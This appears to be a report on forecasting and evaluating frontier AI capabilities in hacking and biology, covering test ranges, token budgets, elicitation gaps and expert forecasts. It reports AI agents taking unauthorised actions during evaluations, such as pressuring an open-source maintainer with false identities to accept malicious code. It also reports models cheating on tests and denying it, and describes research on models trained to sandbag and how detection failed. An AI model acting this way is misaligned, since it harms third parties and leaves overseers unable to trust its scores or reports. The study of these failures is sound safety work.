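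If the improvement is real, it happened under the same model name. AISI points out that its estimates of what the best AI can do can change noticeably with later versions of the same model. A safety rule that requires tests only when a company launches a new model could miss such an improvement.

### What an undefended network can show

AISI concludes from The Last Ones that Mythos Preview can, at a minimum, attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once it has access. It does not conclude that the model could attack a well-defended network. The range had no defenders or defensive software, and models were not penalized for actions that would have set off an alarm. An attack that a real security team would have stopped early could therefore still count as a success.

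Suppose defenders have a 5% chance of noticing each step and end the attack when they do. The chance that all 32 steps go unnoticed is 0.95³², or about 19%. A model that completes 60% of its attacks on the undefended network would then complete about 12% on the defended one. If the chance of being noticed is only 1% per step, it would complete about 43%. AISI's test measured the 60% but not the chance of detection. A model might also act more cautiously if it had evidence that someone was watching, which would make it slower but harder to detect.

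However, many real networks are small and badly defended, so the result describes a danger to the organisations that run them. In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said that recent AI-assisted attacks had exploited no new weaknesses.

The first version of Mythos Preview failed on Cooling Tower because it got stuck in the section made up of ordinary office computers, so the result provided almost no evidence about whether it could attack industrial equipment. On The Last Ones, models were still getting further as they approached the 100-million-token limit, and AISI expected that they would have gone further still with a larger budget.

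Evidence from outside the ranges suggests that the jump was real, at least for finding software flaws. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 50 companies, and partners in its defensive programme used it to find many thousands of serious flaws within weeks. The security company XBOW tested the model independently and found that it missed 42% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6. It was much less impressive at tasks that required judgment, and XBOW rated it mediocre at deciding whether a command was safe to run.

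### When the tests run out

By May 2026 the best models had saturated AISI's short tasks. Only six of the tasks would take a human expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 completed five of them on every attempt, and did the same on the sixth when AISI removed the token limit.

A perfect score on six tasks leaves a model's horizon very uncertain. A model that reliably solves 80% of all ten-hour hacking tasks and always fails the rest has an 80% horizon of ten hours. If AISI picked six ten-hour tasks at random, this model would solve all six about 26% of the time (0.8⁶). It would then score the same as a model that could do tasks ten times as long. The human times for the six actual tasks are also among the least certain, because AISI has few timings for them.

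The token limit keeps the horizon measurable, but the horizon then describes a model under a restriction that a determined attacker would not accept. AISI has since found that the size of the token limit also affects how fast frontier models appear to improve.

Other hacking tests have also become too easy for AI systems. Constantin (2026), in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests*, cites David Slater, a co-founder of the security company Armadin, as saying that the company's AI agents beat every public hacking benchmark within four weeks. In September 2026 SecurityWeek reported that GPT-6 Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks.

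AISI responded by building harder ranges with advice from the NCSC. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the hardest, a simulated company that does sensitive commercial research. Zero Energy has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and its designers did not plant a route for the attacker to find. It took five months to design, build and secure, and AISI meant it to stay difficult for some time. Two models solved it the first time AISI used it:

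| Model | Completed runs solved | Median cost per solution |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | $168 |

These figures come from Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 Sol only that July. The success rate went from the lowest possible value to the highest between one model and the next, so there is no trend to extrapolate. AISI cannot quantify how much harder Zero Energy is than The Last Ones, so the two ranges don't form a scale either. The two successful models still differ in cost, which fell by about 61% from one to the other and could provide a trend once AISI has results from more models.

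Zero Energy has some of the same limits as the older ranges. Its security controls were automatic, with no human team to respond, and it was smaller than most company networks. A mistake in the set-up also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, although they had no passwords or other credentials. AISI treats the result as an attack by someone who already has a foothold, and in its next version it will separately test breaking in and moving through the network. But the models also had no internet access, which a real attacker would have. AISI described the findings as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

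The security company Irregular has a suite that still separates the best models. It is called FrontierCyber and uses real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives these success rates:

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well on the first three levels, and GPT-6 Astra did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones. The labels are evidently a poor guide to what is difficult for a model, so a forecaster could not assume that models will master one level before progressing on the next. The zeros on the elite level also don't show how far away success is, since GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on Zero Energy would have looked just as reassuring.

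### How early each method gave a warning

Extrapolation offered the earliest warning with a date attached, but the date was much too late. Consider a British official in late 2025 who wanted to know when a model would reliably complete eight-hour hacking tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. Getting from 16 minutes to eight hours takes log₂(480 ÷ 16), or about 4.9, doublings. AISI does not count Sonnet 4.5 among the best hacking models of its time, so the second row of the table assumes that the best model's horizon was four times as long:

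| Best horizon in September 2025 | Forecast with 8-month doubling | Forecast with 4.7-month doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 16 minutes | end of 2028 | late summer 2027 |
| 64 minutes (assumed) | late summer 2027 | November 2026 |

Mythos Preview completed all of AISI's tasks of this length by May 2026. Even the earliest forecast in the table was about six months too late, and the latest was more than two and a half years too late. The errors were all in the same direction, as they were in the forecasts for the Cybench hacking exercises. An official who noticed that AISI had nearly halved its estimate of the doubling time in three months could reasonably have planned for an earlier date than either trend implied.

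The revised 4.7-month trend gave people outside the government no warning. AISI made the estimate internally in February and published it in May, when it also reported that two models had already exceeded it.

The ranges gave a short, vague warning before the first complete attack. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed an average of 16 steps of The Last Ones, half the total. This suggested that a complete attack might be close, two months before Mythos Preview managed one, but nobody had a way to predict the date from that result.

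The direct tests of Mythos Preview gave defenders some time to prepare, because Anthropic restricted access to the model. AISI estimated in July 2026 that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards, were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking. If that gap also applied to Mythos Preview, defenders had from April until sometime between August and November. AISI cautions that its measurement does not show whether open models will match the latest jumps as quickly. The gap was six to ten months in 2025, so direct tests have been giving defenders less time to prepare.

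Attacks did increase during that period. In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI would transform hacking and defence, and that "the timeline is not years, it is months". *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that as late as 3 November, experts had not yet seen a rise in attacks to match the surge in newly found flaws. Three weeks later the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). Someone judging the June warning in early November might have called it a false alarm, although the attacks it warned of had probably begun.

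The lead time was therefore about five months from AISI's April results and about three from the Five Eyes alert. However, the test of Mythos Preview should not get credit for predicting these particular attacks, because attacks of this kind may not have needed a model that strong. The NCSC attributed them largely to widely available hacking software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models, and said the tools gave attackers no new capability.

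OpenAI had more warning than the public about its own next model. Its safety rules include a "Critical" level for hacking, which a model can reach by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. In August 2026, OpenAI said that after preliminary tests it could not rule out that the forthcoming GPT-6 Astra was at this level. AISI's Zero Energy results, published on 1 December, supported a Critical rating for both Astra models. Testing before release gave OpenAI time to add safeguards and warned outsiders more than three months before AISI published its results.

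AISI had already revised its forecasts upwards several times during the year, but AI still progressed faster than the government expected. Geo News reports that Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said Zero Energy had not been expected to be beaten until 2027. On the day AISI published the results, the NCSC told organisations to reassess their risk, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026).

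### When the tests reached real systems

The tests themselves became dangerous in the summer of 2026, when models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations, in most cases by basic means (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*).

AISI had an incident of its own between 25 and 28 July. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of seven models on two ranges. The models had access to the open internet, and their developers' misuse filters were switched off. In 10 of the runs, an agent took unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code,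 and AISI has found no evidence of real harm.

AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems on 28 July and stopped the runs within about an hour of discovering what had happened. The team caught the problem through general security monitoring, because AISI had no system for watching that evaluation as it ran. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and they had not escaped from their sealed-off environment. AISI had not reconsidered this access quickly enough as models improved.

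The test itself was partly the cause, since faulty instructions in some runs led an agent to believe that it could not finish the task without going beyond its limits. But agents also misbehaved in runs where they had what they needed to solve the task as intended, and nobody had told them to deceive anyone. Both GPT-5.6 Sol actions came from a single run, so Mythos 5 accounts for the other nine of the ten affected runs. AISI used Mythos 5 in 43 runs, so about 21% of its runs were affected. This is not a reliable estimate of how often the model would do this elsewhere, because most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort, and later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind.

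AISI's later simulations with GPT-6 Astra suggest that clear instructions help a great deal. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that the model went beyond its task in this way in 60 of 499 samples when the researchers did not say whether it could use the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they said it could not. But evaluations involve many runs, and even at the second rate (0.4%), a set of 122 runs would have a 39% chance of including at least one such attempt.

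Anthropic's incidents began when an outside company that built the tests connected the models to the internet by mistake. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access. Anthropic eventually found four cases. According to Reuters, it disclosed the first three on 30 July, then paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models for several weeks and briefly stopped its internal ones, and had resumed the outside tests by 31 August.

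Unlike the ranges, these accidents showed that models could get into some real systems, mostly poorly secured ones, and that an alert person could stop a more elaborate attempt. But they are a poor substitute for a planned test because nobody chose the targets or counted the failures.

Cheating complicates hacking tests as well as METR's software tests. AISI checked five leading models for it, and Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five cheated and that most did not admit it when asked. If a model cheats on a hacking test by leaving the test environment, that may be the most worrying part of the result.

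AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests after the July incident. On 1 October, AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced that the institute could resume most of its evaluation work. It had tightened its controls on internet access, begun monitoring evaluations as they ran, and reassessed how it designed them. The pause lasted about nine weeks. Even on the 4.7-month doubling trend, which the newest models had already exceeded, the length of tasks the best models could complete would have grown by more than a third in that time.

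## The elicitation gap: what a test fails to draw out

AISI's estimate that time horizons for hacking double every 4.7 months came from tests that cut each model off after 2.5 million tokens. When the institute raised that limit, the same models had longer time horizons, and progress from one model to the next looked faster. This is an elicitation gap, the difference between what a model does in a test and what it can do when evaluators do more to draw out its abilities. A score can be too low because the evaluators did too little, as here, or because the model held back.

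### What more tokens reveal

AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports scores for the same models at a range of token budgets. The best models' 80% time horizon on the short hacking tasks was roughly 2 hours at 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours at 50 million. That increase is 2.8 doublings, which would take about 13 months at one doubling every 4.7 months.

The larger budget also made the trend about 60% steeper for models released over the past year. If we apply that figure to the 4.7-month estimate, which covers a slightly different period, the doubling time falls to about 2.9 months. The horizon would then grow about 17-fold in a year instead of sixfold.

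The trend changes because long tasks need more tokens. AISI took 78 hacking tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks, and compared the time each takes a skilled person with the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve it. Token use generally rose with task length, from thousands for something a person does in a minute to millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's, though individual tasks vary a lot. The pattern holds even for the successes that used the fewest tokens, which suggests that long tasks require more work and that agents aren't just wasting tokens on them.

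A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. Suppose an agent needs a million tokens for each hour a task would take a human, so a limit of 2.5 million stops it at tasks of two and a half hours. An older model that can do only one-hour tasks is unaffected, but a newer model that can do 16-hour tasks appears able to do only 2.5-hour tasks. The true improvement between them is four doublings, but the test shows only 1.3. A real example is The Last Ones, AISI's 20-hour simulated attack, which no model completed with a limit below 30 million tokens.

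McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, examined why newer models gain more from a larger budget. They divided progress into three parts. Reach is the share of tasks a model solves in at least two of five attempts, reliability is how often it solves the tasks within its reach, and efficiency is how few tokens it needs for them. Newer models had greater reach on all six benchmarks and were more reliable on five, but they used significantly fewer tokens on only four. A larger budget is most useful to a model that can keep making progress on a hard task, and the newer models were better at this.

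These budgets are small compared with what an attacker could spend. In March 2026, AISI and Irregular had already found that recent models could productively use 10 to 50 times the usual budget. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports an average cost of around $10 for an attempt with a limit of 50 million tokens, and a highest cost of less than $60. About 8% of AISI's tasks could be solved only with more than 10 million tokens. Evaluators set low limits because they have to pay for several attempts at each of many tasks, but an attacker may need to succeed only once.

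### Where extra compute did not help

McFadyen and colleagues gave six models much larger budgets than usual on five benchmarks outside hacking. The gains, averaged over the models, varied widely:

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
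| TerminalBench (tasks at a command line) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (real software issues) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

Software tasks need a lot of compute, but the gains in the third and fourth rows are small because evaluators already use large budgets for them. AISI found that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on these two benchmarks by about 25%. On HealthBench, by contrast, a budget about 600 times as large made almost no difference. AISI's explanation is that extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code or trying out an exploit. A model giving medical advice can't check its answers this way. The grading method or the software around the model may also have hidden some improvement on HealthBench.

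Scores on Humanity's Last Exam also depend on whether answers are checked. When McFadyen and colleagues told the models whether each answer was right and let them try again, scores rose by 25 points from the first answer to the best, compared with 9 points without that feedback. The higher score measures what a model can do for someone who can recognise a correct answer. Attackers are often in that position, because they can test whether an exploit works.

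Studies disagree somewhat about how far the gains continue. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) found that ten leading models reached a plateau as their attempts got longer. It also found that running many attempts in parallel was of limited use, because the models were poor at choosing the right answer from among them. Seven months later, *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) reported that four agent systems kept improving from 100,000 to 100 million tokens, though the gains shrank at the upper end.

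*When Agents Slow Down* has a useful standard for judging such gains. The best of an agent's ten independent attempts will beat a single further attempt ten times out of eleven. Odds of ten to one correspond to 400 points on the Elo scale, so repeated attempts gain 400 points for every tenfold increase in tokens. An agent that gains less than this by continuing with one long attempt would do better to start again, provided there is a way to identify the best attempt.

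METR's researchers also expected a plateau on RE-Bench, the set of machine-learning research problems, because the models of the time seemed far too weak for it. In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, joelbkr reports that scores kept rising as the researchers added attempts, and argues that scores on many other benchmarks would also be higher with more spending. On WeirdML, for example, agents spend at most a few dollars per attempt on tasks that would take hundreds of dollars of human labour. This tight budget may partly explain why WeirdML was the only measure on which Epoch AI found no acceleration with reasoning models.

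### Estimating expensive results from cheap ones

Testing with large budgets is expensive, so evaluators would like to predict the results from tests with smaller ones. On AISI's hacking tasks, each doubling of the budget raises the average success rate by about the same number of percentage points, so the trend looks easy to extend.

However, the average doesn't show what happens on individual tasks. In an example from AISI, a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. Fifty million tokens would also cover 25 attempts of 2 million each. If each of these short attempts had an independent 5% chance of success, at least one would succeed 72% of the time, and long attempts would be unnecessary.

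This fails because the 5% isn't spread evenly across tasks. Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues found in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* that successful attempts at the same task use a fairly similar number of tokens. The model in the example may usually solve a few short tasks within 2 million tokens, but it can't solve a task that needs 20 million, however many times it restarts. The average rises smoothly because each budget increase lets the model solve a few more tasks.

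Jorgensen and colleagues found that 20 runs, each stopped at 1 million tokens, were enough to distinguish one generation of models from the next. The full evaluation runs each of 107 tasks five times with a budget of 50 million tokens per run, or up to 27 billion tokens in all. But it was hard to predict which new tasks a new model would solve, so the short runs could show that a model had improved but not what it had become able to do.

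### Tools, prompts and further training

Researchers had measured elicitation gaps of other kinds well before models could use millions of tokens. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed techniques for improving a finished model and put the gains on a common scale. If a technique raises a model trained with compute C to the score of an ordinary model trained with compute C′, then

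compute-equivalent gain = C′ ÷ C

Toolformer, for example, was a model with 6.7 billion parameters that its developers had fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3, which had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and questions about dates. Its gain on those tests was therefore more than 20. Some other estimates were:

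| Technique | Gain | One-time cost (share of training compute) | Cost of each answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | over 20 on three kinds of test | about 0.1% | unchanged |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | over 9 on many benchmarks | none | 10 times |
| A second model that picks the best of 100 solutions | over 26 on a mathematics benchmark | about 0.05% | 200 times |
| Software that runs the model as an agent | over 10 on a coding benchmark | none | about 80 times |

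Most of the techniques had a gain above 5. If developers increase training compute fourfold each year, a gain of 5 equals about 14 months of that growth, and a gain of 20 about 26 months. The further training usually cost less than 1% as much as the original training, which means many people besides the developer could afford it.

The individual estimates are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, and many of their figures are lower bounds taken from other researchers' papers. Most gains apply only to certain tasks. Training GPT-3 to follow instructions improved its results on tests of that skill as much as using more than 3,900 times the compute would have, but it didn't help on many other language tests. The numbers can't be multiplied together or applied to current models, which already use chains of thought and tools routinely.

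Whatever the exact numbers in the review, an evaluator can try every technique known on the day of the test and still underestimate what the model will do a year later, when someone has invented a better one. Davidson and colleagues suggested leaving a safety buffer for such improvements. Setting the size of that buffer is a form of extrapolation, because it requires an estimate of how much future techniques will add.

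### Abilities that appear only rarely

Even a well-equipped model may succeed only occasionally, and a test with few attempts will probably miss this. If a model has a probability p of success on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, then

chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model succeeds in 1% of its attempts at a task, the chance of at least one success is 5% in five attempts, 63% in 100 and 95% in 300. An evaluator who makes five attempts at each task will usually record this ability as absent. At $10 per attempt, an attacker could make 100 attempts at one task for $1,000, while an evaluator would pay $100,000 to make 100 attempts at each of 100 tasks.

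Putting the average success rate from a few attempts into the formula works only if all the tasks are equally hard. Suppose a model succeeds 2% of the time on half the tasks and never on the rest. Its average is 1%, so the formula gives a forecast of 63% of tasks solved after 100 attempts at each. The model would actually solve about 87% of the first half and none of the second, or about 43% overall. The forecast depends on how many tasks are hard and how many are impossible, and a few failures on a task are not enough to tell which it is.

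Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, tried to solve this problem for mathematics, programming contests and attempts to get round a model's safety training. They used no more than about 100 attempts per problem to predict the share of problems a model would solve at least once in up to 1,000 attempts. They checked these predictions against nearly exact answers from existing data with 10,000 attempts at each problem.

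The usual method had been to plot success against the number of attempts on logarithmic scales and extend a straight line. This often predicted that models would solve more than 100% of the problems. Kazdan and colleagues instead used beta distributions, a flexible family of curves, to estimate how difficulty varied across all the problems, and calculated the success rate from that estimate. They also used more of their attempts on the problems that the model had solved least often, since results on easy problems are little help in predicting success after 1,000 tries. For some models, their predictions had less than a tenth of the squared error of the older methods.

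The method has two limits that matter for dangerous abilities. It assumes that each attempt starts afresh, so it doesn't apply to an agent that learns from its failures, as a persistent attacker would. And with 10,000 attempts per problem, the researchers could not check predictions about success rates much below one in 10,000.

A related question is whether some rare request will get a model to do something harmful once millions of people are using it. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest members of a sample. Each request has some probability p of producing the harmful answer. For most requests p is practically zero, so the danger comes mainly from the few with the highest values. The researchers converted each probability into a score,

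ψ = −ln(−ln p)

which rises as p rises. Among the highest-scoring requests, the logarithm of the share that exceed a given score tends to fall in a straight line. They fitted a line through the ten highest scores in a small test and extended it to find the score that only one request in n would exceed:

ln(1/n) = a · ψ + b

Suppose that the riskiest request in 100 has a 0.01% chance of producing the harmful answer and the riskiest in 1,000 has a 0.1% chance. Then −ln p has fallen from 9.2 to 6.9, or by a quarter. On the straight line, it falls by another quarter with each tenfold increase in n:

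| Number of requests | −ln p for the riskiest | Chance of a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 9.2 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 6.9 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 5.2 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 3.9 | 2% |

Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to predict the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes they tried, the share was 72%. Underestimates, the more dangerous kind of error, made up 34% of the forecasts, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

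The average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. Since 72% of the forecasts were within one order of magnitude, the rest must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so these misses were small in percentage points, but a developer could not rely on any single forecast. The method also assumes that future requests are of the same kind as those in the test, but attackers change their requests when the first ones fail. The largest forecasts covered only about 1,000 times as many requests as the test, far fewer than the billions that a popular model receives.

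It also addresses a narrower question than evaluators of hacking or biology need to answer. Jones and colleagues measured how likely a model was to give a particular answer, which reflects its safety training more than the limit of its knowledge.

### Models trained to hide an ability

More attempts and larger budgets won't help if a model consistently performs below its ability. Researchers can't easily study this in ordinary models, because they don't know what a model could have done. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues avoided this problem in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) by deliberately hiding abilities they knew the models had.

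Researchers trained models to do their best when a password appeared in the prompt and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. One 7-billion-parameter model, for example, wrote code at its normal level with the password and at the level of a 1-billion-parameter model without it. The researchers then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password. Because they knew each model's score with the password, they could measure how much of the ability each method recovered.

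On tasks with long answers, such as code and mathematics, fine-tuning on one good worked solution was often enough to recover most of the ability. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a single letter gives the model little to learn from. Examples from one area of mathematics also unlocked the others, even when the researchers had locked each area with a different password.

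But the method needed good examples. When the researchers used solutions from a weaker model, the locked model became better than that weaker model but often stayed far below its own hidden level, no matter how many solutions they added. They pointed out that this weakens one of Anthropic's tests, in which the company fine-tuned Claude 3 on examples from an earlier Claude. There may be no good examples of an ability that exceeds what human experts can do.

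Reinforcement learning needs only a way of recognising correct answers, and it usually recovered most of the hidden ability in programming. It failed when the model's visible performance was too poor. A model that imitated a very weak one almost never solved a mathematics problem, so training had few correct answers to reinforce. Fine-tuning on tasks the researchers had not locked was also not very effective.

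A password lock is probably easier to undo than a more natural reason for underperforming. The researchers added most of their locks in a short final stage of training. When they instead trained very small models from scratch with the lock in place, unlocking took two to four times as much data. A model that was strategically hiding an ability might also behave differently during fine-tuning, and these models had no reason to.

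### Finding the hidden ability and finding the culprit

The password experiments tested whether evaluators could recover an ability they knew was there. In practice, evaluators would also want to know which models are sandbagging. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, turned this into a contest between two teams of researchers from AISI, Anthropic and the research organisation FAR.AI. The red team prepared five models, two of which it had trained to underperform on certain tests, and the blue team had to identify those two.

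In the first round, the blue team could read the models' answers, try different prompts and examine internal activity, but could not train the models. It classified only one of the five models correctly. Cedar, one of the two sandbagging models, had learned to imitate a real weaker model, and its mistakes looked ordinary. Prompting misled the team because irrelevant text in the prompt sometimes raised honest models' scores a lot, and Cedar's rose less than theirs.

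A detector trained to recognise deception from a model's internal activity pointed to Cedar. But the red team had taught some models to use double negatives, which also set off the detector, and the blue team didn't trust it enough to act on the result.

In the second round, the blue team could fine-tune the models. Training Cedar on a single correct example from the test restored all of its hidden performance, and the team confidently identified it as sandbagging. The other sandbagging model, Oak, underperformed on only one test, a set of hacking exercises. The same method would have raised its score there by about 35 percentage points, but the team ran out of time before it could set up training for tasks that involve tools, so it missed Oak. The team also continued to suspect an honest model whose score had risen by ten points, and it classified two of the five models correctly.

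These results are more useful for measuring ability than for detecting deception. To decide whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, an evaluator needs its full score, not the reason the first score was low. Fine-tuning on the test's own tasks removed the sandbagging in both models, and Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers do this routinely. Training models not to refuse requests instead recovered none of the lost performance, and training on a different task didn't work on a model that underperformed selectively. The experiment involved only a few models, all with abilities for which good examples were easy to obtain, so it can't show how often the recommended method would fail.

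### Signs of holding back in ordinary models

A model that nobody has trained to sandbag would have to recognise a test before it could sandbag on it. Taylor and colleagues cite studies from 2024 and 2025 in which leading models showed some awareness of being evaluated and behaved differently during evaluations. They also cite studies in which models could lower their performance to match that of a weaker system. These results show that models have the abilities that sandbagging requires, but not that a model has used them to hide a dangerous ability from its developer.

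Evaluators can also misinform a model about whether it is in a simulation, as happened in Anthropic's hacking evaluations in 2026. If the model's behaviour depends on what it believes about its situation, its score may change with the instructions even when the task stays the same.

A model might also do worse on a test without any plan to appear weaker. Suppose its training has made it reluctant to help with harmful work, and the task is to write an attack on a power station. Evaluators would know they had no valid score if the model refused openly, but they would record a low score if it tried less hard without saying so. A simple check is to present the same task in several ways and see whether the score changes.

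### Whether a score below the trend gives it away

If the best models have been improving steadily and a new one scores well below the trend line, it may be withholding ability. A forecast could therefore serve as a check on a test. How useful this check is depends on how often models that aren't withholding ability also fall below the line.

Suppose evaluators test 1,000 models, ten of which are sandbagging, and treat any score below the trend's 95% interval as suspicious. Suppose also that eight of the ten sandbagging models score below the interval. About 25 of the 990 honest models will too, because 2.5% of honest scores are that low by chance. Only eight of the 33 suspicious models, or 24%, would then be sandbagging. If the interval is too narrow and 10% of honest models fall below it, the share drops to about 7%.

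Models often score lower than expected on individual tasks without deliberately underperforming. AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the suite. Models with the same general ability also have different strengths, as the capability index showed with Claude and Gemini. If a model is strong in everything else but scores low on hacking, the reason might only be that its developer put less effort into training it to hack.

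The blue team in the auditing contest made this kind of mistake with Yew, one of the honest models. Yew was small but had extra layers that did nothing, so it appeared to have many more parameters than it used. The team expected a model of that apparent size to do better, and so found ordinary failures, such as repeating commands that had already failed, suspicious.

The check can also miss a model that is holding back. If the trend predicts a score of 40% and a new model could score 70%, it can hide its extra ability by scoring 40% without raising suspicion. Yet evaluators most need an accurate score when ability jumps unexpectedly. The trend may also be too low, since it comes from earlier tests with their own elicitation gaps. Every model on AISI's original hacking trend had the same limit of 2.5 million tokens, so a new model could match that trend while most of its ability remained hidden.

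Comparing a model with itself is more informative. Evaluators can repeat a test with a larger budget, a different task description or some fine-tuning, and a large rise shows that the first score was too low. A score below the trend is a reasonable way to choose which models to retest. But the size of the rise isn't a reliable measure of how much the model was withholding, because fine-tuning can also teach it something new. Oak's score on the hacking exercises rose by about 35 points after training on one example, but by only 13 with the password that unlocked its hidden ability.

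## Biological weapons: exam scores, expert forecasts and a laboratory trial

An AI agent can carry out a hacking attack by itself, but someone who wants to make a biological weapon still has to do the laboratory work. Evaluators therefore try to measure both what a model knows and uplift, the improvement in what a person can do with the model's help. In two studies, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and experienced forecasters about an exam in practical virology and a trial with novices in a real laboratory. The respondents expected models to master the exam years later than they did, and to help the novices far more than they did.

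### An exam for virologists

The exam is the Virology Capabilities Test, which the pandemic-prevention organisation SecureBio published with the Center for AI Safety in April 2025. Each of its 322 questions describes a problem with an experiment, often with a picture, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025) says 57 virologists helped to develop the test, while SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* reports that 68 experts contributed more than 500 draft questions. Other experts reviewed each draft without knowing who had written it. SecureBio dropped any question that non-experts could answer by searching the web, and left out some material it considered too hazardous.

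Virologists averaged 22.1% on questions that SecureBio had matched to their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test and did better than 94% of the virologists on the questions each had answered.

The answer key records what several virologists agreed on, and individual virologists matched it less often than SecureBio had expected. SecureBio thinks models do well because their training text contains the views of many specialists. It also found a few questions on which models consistently disagreed with the key. If the key is wrong on some of these, a better model would lose marks for correct answers, and the test would become less useful as models improve.

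A high score shows that a model can give good advice about laboratory problems. SecureBio points out that the test does not measure how hazardous a model is, because virologists use all the methods it covers for beneficial research every day. Developers still use the test, with the same caveat. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes it as a measure of relevant knowledge, not of the ability to misuse biology from start to finish.

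AI Frontiers drew a much stronger conclusion from the scores. It argued that biological attacks have been rare partly because only a few hundred people have trained in top virology programmes. Giving hundreds of millions of people the same skills, it argued, would raise the chance of a deliberate release by orders of magnitude. This assumes that most would-be attackers are held back by a lack of good advice. If most would fail for some other reason, better advice would add much less to the risk.

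### Forecasting the exam

For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), Williams, Righetti and colleagues surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records. They asked about the exam before SecureBio published its scores. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, respondents estimated the risk that people would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000, and the median expert estimate was 0.3%. The researchers then asked how the estimate would change if AI had reached various abilities by early 2026. If AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, the median rose to 1.5%.

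Most respondents did not expect AI to match the best team until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio then ran the comparison and found that o3 already matched it in April 2025, so the typical forecast was at least five years too late.

The forecasters were partly wrong about models that already existed. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, was the first model to beat the median virologist, but nobody knew this until SecureBio tested it. Matching the best team is harder than beating the median individual, but a year of rising scores would still have given forecasters a trend to extend. They had no such trend because the test was new.

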